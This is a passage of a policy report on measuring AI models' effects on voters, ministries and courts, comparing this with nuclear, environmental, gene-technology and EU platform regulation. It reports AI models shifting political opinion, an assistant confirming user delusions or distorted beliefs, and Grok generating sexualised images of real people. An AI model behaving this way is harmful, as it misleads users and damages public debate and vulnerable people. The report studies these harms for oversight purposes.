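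A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points, about three fewer than the March 2025 version, though the two were thought to be the same size and differed mainly in their later training. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. They had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. So when a developer publishes a model's weights, other people may be able to make the model more persuasive than it was in the developer's own test.

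The second model had learned to choose replies from more than 56,000 earlier conversations with known results. Data collected to measure persuasion can therefore also be used to increase it. Partly for this reason, and partly because the transcripts often contain personal information, the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, does not allow the researchers to share most of them. A duty to disclose findings would have to allow for such restrictions.

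All of these experiments gave the models a side to argue for, whereas a voter who asks an assistant about tax plans only wants an explanation. A developer could test for an unintended slant by randomly giving some volunteers the current assistant and others a version that specialists had balanced. If the slant moved opinion by half a point and changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A study that size would be expensive but well within the size of the 2025 experiments.

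### What usage records reveal

A developer's records come from people pursuing their own ends, while volunteers in a study do what a researcher asks, so the records can be used to answer different questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

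The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations. A small model first removed those barely related to the subject, such as purely technical work, and any in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model rated the rest from none to severe for each kind of risk. The risk of distorting reality, for example, counted as mild if Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

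About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and below 1% of those on software development. Evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations.

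These figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate case that the model rates as severe still counts as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that a small share of such errors could change their measured rate considerably. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the results as precise.

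The classifier analyzes one conversation at a time, without data on what happens afterward. It can't record the harm when someone follows bad advice and never comes back to complain, so the researchers believe they have undercounted actual harm. The first filter would also discard conversations in which a campaigner openly asked for letters under invented names, though a study of the ministry's consultation would need them. An openly biased answer about tax plans would count as a moderate risk, but a slant that is defensible in each answer would probably go undetected every time.

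One of the paper's examples resembles the ministry's case. A person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment does not reflect their view. If that view appeared in the conversation, a classifier might detect the mismatch, but it could not measure how 10,000 such comments affected officials' understanding of public opinion.

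Companies already collect users' ratings of conversations, but these would be a bad substitute for studying the effects directly. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. A developer that looked only at ratings might conclude that these conversations had gone well.

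### From one conversation to an electorate

The persuasion experiments measure the effect on people who have talked to a model, and most voters may never do so. Developers can roughly estimate the effect on a whole electorate by multiplying three numbers: the average shift among people who talk to the model, the share of voters who do, and the share of the shift that lasts until polling day. Suppose the shift is 10 points on the 100-point scale, 2% of voters talk to the model, and one third of the effect persists. The average shift across the electorate is then 10 × 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.07 points.

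| What changes | Average shift across the electorate, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 10 points, 2% reached, one third persists | 0.07 |
| Shift of 5 points | 0.03 |
| Shift of 15 points | 0.10 |
| One seventh persists | 0.03 |
| The whole effect persists | 0.20 |
| 0.2% of voters reached | 0.007 |
| 20% of voters reached | 0.67 |

The experiments put plausible limits on two of these inputs. Most of the measured shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and more than a third of the shift persisted after one month and about a seventh after five to ten months. The number of voters reached has no such limits and could be a few thousand or half the country. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the number of people who see a piece of online content usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. They also doubt that many people would sustain a 14-minute political conversation, the typical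 length in their experiments, without being paid. Reach is the input that a developer can count in its own records, though only once the model is in use.

A shift of 0.07 points would also be nearly impossible to confirm with opinion polls. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, polls before and after the campaign would each need about 1.5 million respondents for the change to exceed the usual margin of error. Even then, the polls would not show what caused it.

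This calculation assumes that only one side uses the model and that its conversations don't replace other campaign contact. If a rival campaign reached 1.5% of voters with an equally persuasive model, the two would largely cancel out, leaving a shift of less than 0.02 points. If the voters reached would otherwise have talked to a canvasser, the net immediate effect on them would be nearer 6 points than 10. The shift could also be larger than average in some places. If everyone the model reached lived in a tenth of the constituencies, the shift there would be about 0.67 points, which might decide a close seat.

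Repeated use could raise the estimate. Most of the experiments measured the effect of one conversation, but someone might consult an assistant every week for years. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each conversation only renews an effect that would otherwise fade.

The sum also doesn't measure trust. Two campaigns could flood an electorate with persuasive and partly false claims and leave millions of voters unsure what to believe about the parties or the vote count, yet the sum would be zero if their persuasive effects cancelled out. It would also be zero for the ministry's letters, because the people who send them need not have changed their minds about anything. A developer could therefore get a small figure for persuasion and still know very little about damage to institutions.

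### What happens to institutions

Neither the persuasion experiments nor the Claude.ai study measured an effect on a court, a ministry or a newsroom. Akbulut and colleagues say that experiments with individuals only partly address the manipulation of groups or societies. Hackenburg and colleagues write that researchers would need to know how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion, and for whom, before they could estimate a net effect on society from single conversations.

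Even a company with excellent records can find it hard to attribute a change to one model. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it kept rising for months instead of jumping at the release. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations, even though they knew the release dates and all the conversations came from one company's product.

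A ministry would have far less evidence. Suppose a typical consultation drew 2,000 letters before a chatbot was released and 12,000 a year later. To show that the chatbot had caused harm, someone would have to establish that AI wrote the extra letters, that this chatbot, rather than a competitor's, wrote them, and that officials made a worse decision because of them. A more controversial regulation or a well-organised campaign group could also explain the increase.

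Researchers could make some progress on each step. Comparing the letters with developers' stored output, as the previous section described, would help with the first two, and so would an accidental outage. If the chatbot went down for two days and 30% fewer letters arrived, it probably accounted for at least 30% of the usual letters, since some of its users would have switched to another chatbot or waited.

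Researchers might even be able to test the last step before release. One group of officials could estimate public opinion from 2,000 genuine letters, and another from the same letters mixed with 10,000 written by the new model. The researchers would know what the genuine writers thought, so they could measure the error in each group's estimate. The experiment would not show how a ministry adapts over the years, perhaps by ignoring letters altogether, which would itself be an institutional effect.

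Slower effects can also be hard to attribute to a single model. If junior lawyers lose the skill of drafting rulings, researchers could compare courts that adopted AI early with courts that adopted it late, provided that the two groups did not differ in other ways that matter. This comparison would measure the effect of drafting with AI in general, rather than the effect of the particular model each court bought. If the courts used four similar models, and any of them would have had the same effect, withdrawing one would not have prevented the loss, even though the four together caused it. The question of how much harm one model did may then have no useful answer, however good the data.

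### When each effect becomes measurable

Before release, a developer can test whether a model writes convincing letters in bulk, gives voters the wrong polling date, describes political parties unevenly or makes false claims when it argues. It can also measure short-term persuasion in volunteers. The four experiments with human persuaders took about seven months, but much of that time went on recruiting and coaching experts. Google DeepMind has also published the materials for its own method, so a routine test could be much quicker. The results would apply only to the model version, subjects and countries in the test. Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm in order to measure it.

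A developer can learn only after release how many people use a model for politics, what they ask, and whether they return every week. It could begin to study persistence before release by having volunteers talk to the model, but a follow-up after five to ten months would take longer than the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the company might well have replaced the model by then. In practice, a developer would have to base its estimate of persistence on an older model.

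Some of the gravest effects cannot yet be measured adequately at either stage. Nobody can yet say how much one model has changed a country's trust in its elections or the quality of its public debate, or whether many small effects are building towards the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Some of these outcomes have no agreed scale, and there is no otherwise identical country without the model to compare with. Better records from developers would help, but they would not provide a scale or a comparison country.

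With preparation, developers could measure some effects that they cannot measure now. A company could introduce a new feature in randomly chosen regions first, keep separate usage records for each version, and pay for surveys of courts or consultations before the model arrives. The surveys are the most urgent, because once courts and ministries have started using a model, nobody can measure what they were like without it.

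## Social assessment in nuclear power, construction and gene technology

Environmental law has required surveys of that kind for decades. US federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they approve certain projects, and the statement describes the area as it is before work begins, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah. Britain's rules on new nuclear reactors and Norway's on genetically modified organisms go further. They also require someone to decide whether the technology is worth having.

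| Procedure | What triggers it | Who writes the study | Who decides | Can a bad finding stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear safety case | Plans to build and run a reactor at a site | The operator | The nuclear regulator | Yes |
| British nuclear justification | A new class or type of activity involving radiation | The applicant, for reactors usually a trade association | A minister, with Parliament's approval | Yes |
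| US environmental impact statement | A major federal action with significant effects on the environment | The federal agency responsible | The same agency | Not by itself |
| Norwegian gene technology assessment | An application to release or sell a modified organism | The applicant, followed by public advisory bodies | The government | Yes |

### Two decisions about one reactor

In March 2026 the British environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, approved a new reactor design, as the UK government announced in *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026). To build the reactor, an operator still needs planning consent, environmental permits and a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Before granting a licence, the regulator assesses the operator's safety case, organisation and emergency plans, and it can halt operations later.

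The minister's decision is called justification. It applies an international radiation protection principle that any change in people's exposure should do more good than harm. Regulations made in 2004 prohibit new classes or types of activity involving radiation until a minister has found them justified, according to a UK government note to an earlier decision. The minister considers economic, social and environmental effects as well as health, safety and waste. The minister must consult eight bodies, including the nuclear regulator, which has no vote.

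The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for regulatory justification of the Rolls-Royce design in July 2024, and a public consultation in late 2025 drew 50 responses. In the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, the minister cites benefits including low-carbon electricity, a more secure energy supply and up to 3,000 jobs at the peak of construction of the first project. The government expects to build that project at Wylfa in North Wales. The minister weighed these benefits against the risks of radiation and accidents. The most exposed members of the public should receive less than 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year from a reactor, compared with an average of 2.6 from all sources. A large nuclear accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but the minister accepted that the design and the regulations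 made one unlikely.

The document's summary lists these findings together without converting them into a common unit. The minister also decided without complete information. Nobody yet knew exactly what the electricity would cost, and the final radiation doses to workers depended on design work still to come. A decision about social worth can therefore be made under considerable uncertainty if someone has the authority to make it.

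Under a similar division for AI, technical assessors would review the developer's safety case, and someone answerable to voters would judge the model's social worth. A good result on one question would not make up for a bad result on the other, just as a reactor that fails on safety does not get a licence even if it would create 3,000 jobs. This would prevent the hidden trade-offs that worry critics of a broad definition of safety.

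The weakness is that the minister may not be neutral. The Rolls-Royce design had already received a public grant of up to £210 million, and the state-owned company Great British Energy – Nuclear had chosen it as the preferred design for the country's first small reactors. Reynolds's department is not responsible for energy, but she belongs to the same government. With AI, the problem would be greater because ministers have their own stake in political debate.

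### What justification has changed

Justification can block a reactor, but there is little sign that it has changed one. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an independent taskforce, lists three earlier designs that ministers approved and mentions none that they refused. According to the review, the decisions often consist of high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power and standard text about the law and reactor designs. The process can add as much as two years of work. Each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and can cost the developer a similar amount.

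The absence of refusals does not prove that the rule has no effect, since a company with a poor case may never apply. But the taskforce also found that the nuclear regulator, the environmental regulators and the planning authorities later examine the same issues in more detail. It thought a project was implausibly unlikely to obtain planning permission and a site licence and then fail justification. Government guidance states instead that the procedures consider some of the same factors for different purposes and may weigh them differently.

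The complaint about duplication is weaker for AI, because it depends on later stages assessing the same effects. A developer that releases a chatbot does not then face a planning inquiry into the chatbot's effect on public consultations. If the release decision leaves that effect out, there may be no later decision that takes it into account.

The taskforce's comparison with medical scanners is more useful. The maker of a new CT scanner must meet technical and safety standards but does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. By contrast, each reactor design has received a separate decision since 2009, although all four approved designs are light water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling. The UK government responded by promising to work with Great British Energy – Nuclear on a single application for all light water reactors, and said it would consider changing the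 law if that proved impossible.

An AI regulator could likewise study a class of uses, such as drafting court rulings, just once, and examine a new model only where it differed from the others. This would suit effects that are hard to attribute to one product, such as junior lawyers losing skills.

However, a class decision can overlook scale. The Rolls-Royce decision does not restrict how many reactors an operator may put on one site, as Truman notes in *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*. That is tolerable because the same legal limits on public exposure apply however many reactors there are. No such limit applies to how many voters consult one AI assistant, and that number largely determines how much a slant in its answers matters.

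### The environmental impact statement

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to write an impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Granting a permit to a private company can count as such an action. The agency must describe the likely effects and compare the proposal with alternatives, including not going ahead. The same agency then makes the decision.

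The US Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how little an environmental impact statement binds the agency that prepares it. The Forest Service had decided to issue a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington state, and opponents argued that its statement did too little to protect the valley's mule deer. A lower court ruled that the statement had to include a complete plan for reducing the damage and a worst-case analysis where the facts were uncertain.

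The Supreme Court rejected both requirements. An agency has to discuss in reasonable detail how the damage could be reduced, but it does not have to adopt any of the measures it discusses. Lexplug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* summarises the ruling as saying that the law exists to prevent uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. The Court wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire deer herd would be lost, provided that it followed the procedure.

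In the terms used for AI, the Act imposes a study duty and a disclosure duty but no release condition. Under a similar rule, a developer could publish a study showing that its chatbot would overwhelm public consultations, which would give the ministry some warning, and still release the chatbot the next day.

For years the duty had more force in practice than its wording suggests, because opponents could ask a court to cancel an approval if the statement had left something out. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an article by two attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, argues that lower courts had turned a procedural law into one that was often fatal to federal projects. The foundation litigates against government regulation, so its lawyers are not neutral. Still, if courts could void an AI model's release because of gaps in a study, a duty merely to carry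 out the study could become a release condition in practice.

### The 2025 ruling and the limits of cause

The Supreme Court made that outcome much less likely on 29 May 2025. Seven counties in Utah wanted a railway of about 88 miles, mainly to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency responsible for railways, approved it after a long environmental study. A court of appeals overturned the approval, partly because the board had not adequately examined the extra oil drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere.

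All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Court held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in these cases, and that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway. The Court called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis. A project also no longer always loses its approval while the agency corrects a defective statement, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

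An AI developer could similarly argue that it supplies a model, much as the railway supplies transport, and that a campaigner's decision to flood a consultation is a separate act. This argument is weaker for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it can limit bulk letter-writing or close accounts, whereas the railway board had no power over drilling or refining. A developer that has published the model's weights is closer to the board's position.

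A 1983 ruling bears more directly on institutions and public opinion. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner wanted to restart its undamaged reactor. People Against Nuclear Energy, an association of local residents, argued that a restart would severely damage their psychological health. According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, they also claimed that it would harm the stability and cohesiveness of nearby communities, which is a societal effect in the full sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to take evidence on either claim.

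In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, the US Supreme Court sided with the commission. It accepted that Congress cared about human health and welfare, but held that Congress had chosen to pursue those goals by protecting the physical environment. An agency therefore has to study an effect only if a change in the physical environment causes it fairly directly. The residents' distress would have come from the risk of an accident, which the Court did not count as a change in the physical environment.

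*Psychological harm after PANE*, a law article on the case, argues that the ruling is less restrictive than it appears, because agencies must generally still consider psychological effects if the causal link is close enough. They might have to consider the effects of noise that keeps a neighbourhood awake, for example, but not fear of an accident.

Neither reading would cover a loss of trust in elections. If voters stop believing results because they know that anyone can forge a recording, the damage comes from what they believe is possible, not from a change in the physical environment. A law modelled on this Act would have to list effects on institutions as a separate subject and specify how close the causal link must be. Otherwise, courts could easily reason as they did about Three Mile Island.

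### Time, length and the current rules

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) counted 1,903 final statements. The council, part of the president's office, measured the time between an agency announcing a statement and completing it.

| Period of completion | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median years per statement | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
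| Share finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% |

The median for 2024 alone was 2.2 years. A small number of very slow cases, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years, pull the average well above the median. An earlier report by the Council on Environmental Quality (2020) measured the time to the agency's formal decision and found an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5, so quoting the average instead of the median makes the system look a year slower.

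About 99% of federal environmental reviews take a shorter form than these statements, either a brief assessment or a finding that a whole category of action needs no detailed study. Transport officials completed their brief assessments in 9.6 months on average between 2021 and 2023. A law on AI could likewise reserve full studies for a small share of releases, although someone would have to decide which ones.

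In 2020 the council put the average length of a full statement at about 660 pages and the median at about 450. The Center for Growth and Opportunity gives an average of more than 1,000, possibly because the two treat appendices differently.

The recorded times do not show how much delay the studies cause, because the council did not subtract periods when work stopped, for example when a developer ran short of money or changed its plans. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main reason a project is late. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the council's own caution that its times include pauses supports part of it.

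The rules have changed repeatedly. Hochman (2026) lists a 2020 regulation that narrowed the range of effects agencies had to study, a 2022 regulation that restored much of it, and a 2023 statute that set the first legal deadlines. Agencies had two years to complete a full statement and one year for a brief assessment. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to move towards rescinding its regulations. The council rescinded them that year, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures, the statute itself and court rulings. A company subject to a comparable AI rule might have to redesign its studies after each election.

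### Whether the studies change projects

There is little evidence on this question, even after more than fifty years of impact statements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that there was little information on the costs and benefits of these reviews. Agencies did not routinely track what they spent on them, and most of the benefits were hard to quantify.

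Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed research on environmental assessment more widely in 2004 and concluded that assessments had only a limited effect on whether authorities approved projects and how developers designed them. They suggested that this was mainly because the assessments were poorly connected to the decisions they were supposed to inform. That matches the worry that, under a separate duty for AI, no one might be obliged to use the studies.

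Measuring a study's influence is difficult even with good records. A researcher can count the changes between the draft statement and the final one, but this misses any harmful option that the agency dropped before the draft because it expected trouble. It also includes changes that the agency would have made anyway. The cause of the outcome is also unclear in the Methow Valley case, where opponents of the ski resort lost in the Supreme Court, yet nobody ever built it. The lawsuit may have contributed by delaying the project, but the developers also had a long dispute over water rights.

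An AI developer could make such an evaluation easier by recording its intended release plan before a study begins, then publishing what it changed and why alongside the findings. Outsiders could not be sure that the first plan was sincere, but they could compare it with the final one.

### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 makes social questions part of the decision to approve the release of a genetically modified organism, such as a crop with a gene for resistance to a weedkiller. Officials may approve a release only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether it would benefit society and promote sustainable development. The Act's stated purpose includes ensuring that the use of these organisms is ethically justifiable.

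These terms are too broad to apply directly, so regulations issued in 2005 spell them out, mainly as questions. Those on benefit to society include whether there is a need for the product, whether it helps to solve a social problem, whether it is clearly better than products already on the market, and whether it would cause difficulties for existing production that ought to continue. The regulations set no score or pass mark. A scientific committee assesses the risks to health and the environment, while the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board gives advice on social benefit, sustainability and ethics. Norway separates the two kinds of expertise, as Britain does for reactors, but brings them together in one decision.

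Missing information has been a persistent problem. Most applications come from companies seeking access to the whole European market, and European procedures concentrate on health and environmental risk. The applications therefore tend to contain little about social effects, such as how a modified soybean has affected farmers in the countries that grow it. In response, the Advisory Board developed more detailed questions for particular kinds of crop, including those in a 2014 report on crops that tolerate weedkillers. A small country that asked global AI developers to study how their systems affect its courts could have the same problem, unless it made the studies a condition of access and developers valued its market enough to do them.

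Two Norwegian decisions on genetically modified plants do not show that the social criteria have ever decided an application by themselves. Norway has allowed imports of cut carnations with altered colours, which met no urgent social need. This suggests that a weak social benefit does not rule out approval when the risk is negligible. In 2012 the government prohibited GT73, an oilseed rape that tolerates a weedkiller. The possibility that spilled seed would spread in the wild counted heavily against it, and that environmental objection could have been enough without any judgement about social benefit.

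Gene editing can now make small changes that might also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, and many researchers think the Act's full assessment is excessive for such organisms. A committee appointed by the Norwegian government was divided in its 2023 report over how far to relax the rules. Even so, the requirement to consider social benefit has lasted for three decades in a wealthy democracy. Such a law is therefore workable, but it is much harder to tell whether it improves decisions.

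### A dam has a site

The comparison with AI is weakest for construction. An assessor studying a dam can map the reservoir, count the households it will flood and record the fish in the river before work begins. The residents know they will be affected, so they can speak at a hearing, and in the United States they can usually sue because the harm is their own. Nobody could list everyone affected by a general-purpose model that writes letters to a ministry, complaints to a housing tribunal and computer code. A voter who thinks public debate has become slightly worse would struggle to convince an American court that she had been personally harmed.

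Predicting what would happen without the project is also harder for a chatbot than for a dam. If the government refuses the dam, the river stays roughly as it is. If one developer withholds a chatbot, many of its users will turn to a competitor's, so comparing the new model with a world without chatbots would exaggerate its effects. The study should compare it with the models people would otherwise use, and those may change during the study. The median time for a full impact statement was 2.2 years in 2024, which could easily be longer than the model stays on the market.

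Engineers cannot easily move a dam once they have built it, so the law requires most of the assessment before approval. But an AI developer can change a model on its own servers within days. Unless it publishes the weights, it can therefore leave more of the assessment until people are using the model.

Some uses of AI do have a site, such as a court that buys a tool for drafting rulings. An assessor can interview the judges, test the junior lawyers' skills and compare how litigants fare before and after the court adopts the tool. Most of what environmental assessors know about surveys and hearings would be useful there.

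Reactor justification and the Norwegian Act are better guides than the dam for assessing the general model behind the tool, because neither depends on a particular place. The British minister judged the Rolls-Royce design and left local effects to other authorities, and Norwegian officials judge a product that people may sell anywhere in the country. Officials can ask whether a reactor is worth having for its power, or an oilseed crop for its oil and animal feed. But a minister who asked the same question about a general-purpose model would have to add up thousands of unrelated uses, and a favourable total would not help the ministry with 12,000 letters to read.

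## Social assessment of online platforms and computing research

Large online platforms have almost as many uses as a general-purpose AI model, and nobody could add up all the good and bad effects of either. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to study a list of specific harms, including harm to public debate, but not to determine whether their benefits outweigh their harms overall.

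### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use every month. The European Commission designates these services, which include Facebook, TikTok and X as well as marketplaces and pornography sites. Their duties follow a yearly cycle:

1. *Assessment.* Under Article 34, a company must identify and analyse systemic risks that arise from the design of its service or from how people use it. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, quotes the list of risks, which includes negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". A company must also carry out an assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
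2. *Mitigation.* Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. It might change its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees.
3. *Audit.* An independent firm, which the company hires and pays, checks its compliance. The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.
4. *Publication.* Within three months of receiving the audit, the company must publish it together with the assessment and an account of its mitigation measures. It may leave out confidential information.

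If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings. In a final decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes before that decision.

The Act therefore imposes a study duty, a disclosure duty and a duty to act on the findings. It does not impose a release condition, because a platform that has properly assessed a new feature can launch it without approval.

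In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so OpenAI's first assessment is due in December 2026. The public may wait much longer to read it. The first platforms had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023, but most people first saw them in November 2024.

The wording of Article 34 seems to cover both problems that company scaling policies miss. A slant in ChatGPT's answers about tax plans would arise from the design of the service, and letters that flood a ministry's consultation from its use. But OpenAI could argue that its designation as a search engine does not cover letter-writing. The duty also applies to the service rather than the model. If campaigners wrote their letters with another company's product built on the same OpenAI model, OpenAI would not have to count them in its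 assessment of ChatGPT.

### What the companies have published

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that child safety dominated the latest round of reports. Most companies compared their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. This suggests that companies write more, and more comparably, about a subject once a regulator has explained what it expects.

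Generative AI has also gone from a marginal topic in these documents to a central one. In 2025 most companies described it as an emerging threat, whereas in 2026 they discussed it under many kinds of harm. Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear what proportion of the platform's synthetic videos this covered.

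In a March 2025 review of the first published assessments, a group of civil society organisations complained that companies focused on what users post and said too little about the design of their own services. The group also found little evidence on whether the companies' safeguards worked.

A company can also leave an awkward product out of its study. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three annual reports by X and found that none assessed the risks of Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" on the grounds that its controls were managing it. That rating depends on how well the controls work, which is what an outsider most needs to check.

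The audits provide a check by putting disagreements on record, but a company can receive a bad audit without changing its practices. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that visitors would move to less safe sites. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir.

### Fines for a bad assessment

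By early December 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

| Company | Date | Fine | Does it rest on the assessment duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | No: misleading verification marks, a poor advertising archive and restricted data for researchers |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Yes, entirely |
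| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Yes, together with the duty to mitigate |

The European Commission found that Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own site (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also found that Temu underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods and did not properly examine how its recommendations could spread them. To show that Temu had underestimated the problem, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the phone chargers it bought failed basic safety tests.

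Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The second point fairly describes how slowly the process works, since about two years passed between the assessment and the fine.

AliExpress relied on a single indicator that did not properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal products off the site, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*. It also failed to properly assess whether it employed enough people to review such products.

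Neither fine concerns public debate. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2024 over TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania's highest court annulled a presidential vote, but none of the three fines came from that case. Regulators cannot test a platform's effect on civic discourse by buying a sample, as they can with a charger.

Some of Temu's faults would still be easy to recognise in a study of elections. Suppose OpenAI assessed ChatGPT's effect on an election by summarising academic papers about chatbots, and never looked at what voters had asked ChatGPT. The Commission could call that assessment inadequate without measuring any change in the country's public debate, because it would need to know only what evidence the company had and whether the company had used it.

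### The Grok investigation

The European Commission's case over Grok is the closest test so far of the duty to assess a feature before launch. In late 2025 and early 2026, people could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to produce sexualised images of women and children. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. According to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok AI*, investigators are asking whether X assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it submitted a specific assessment before deploying Grok's features.

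The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it either way. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave out an AI product by treating it as another provider's service. X acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI features can make intimate images easier to fake, but Scott and Jahangir note that it mostly treated this as a risk from content made elsewhere.

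This case is easier than one about public debate would be, because it concerns sexual images of children, which are illegal whatever anyone's politics. The Commission therefore does not have to decide what a healthy use of the feature would look like.

### Whether companies change

A published study does not by itself make a company reduce a risk. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and address scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding.

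The prospect of a fine has had a more visible effect. Three days earlier the Commission announced that Meta would let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of the usual 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Preliminary findings in October 2025 had exposed the company to a penalty that could have exceeded €12 billion. The duty to provide reporting tools is separate from the risk assessment, though, and the remedy in this dispute was unusually easy to specify.

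Fines can also meet resistance. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its penalty, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. US officials have called the Act censorship. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission still accepted corrective measures from X in July, so a company can comply while it litigates.

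Outsiders have had trouble judging the Commission's own work. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) recounts that his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked for the full decision against X, which the US House of Representatives published before the Commission did. The Commission argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. But if the Commission keeps its reasoning private, other companies will learn less about what a good assessment contains.

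### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook paid for a study of its effects on a whole country, Myanmar, before Europe had any law requiring such studies. Facebook was more or less the only part of the internet that most people online in Myanmar used. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred.

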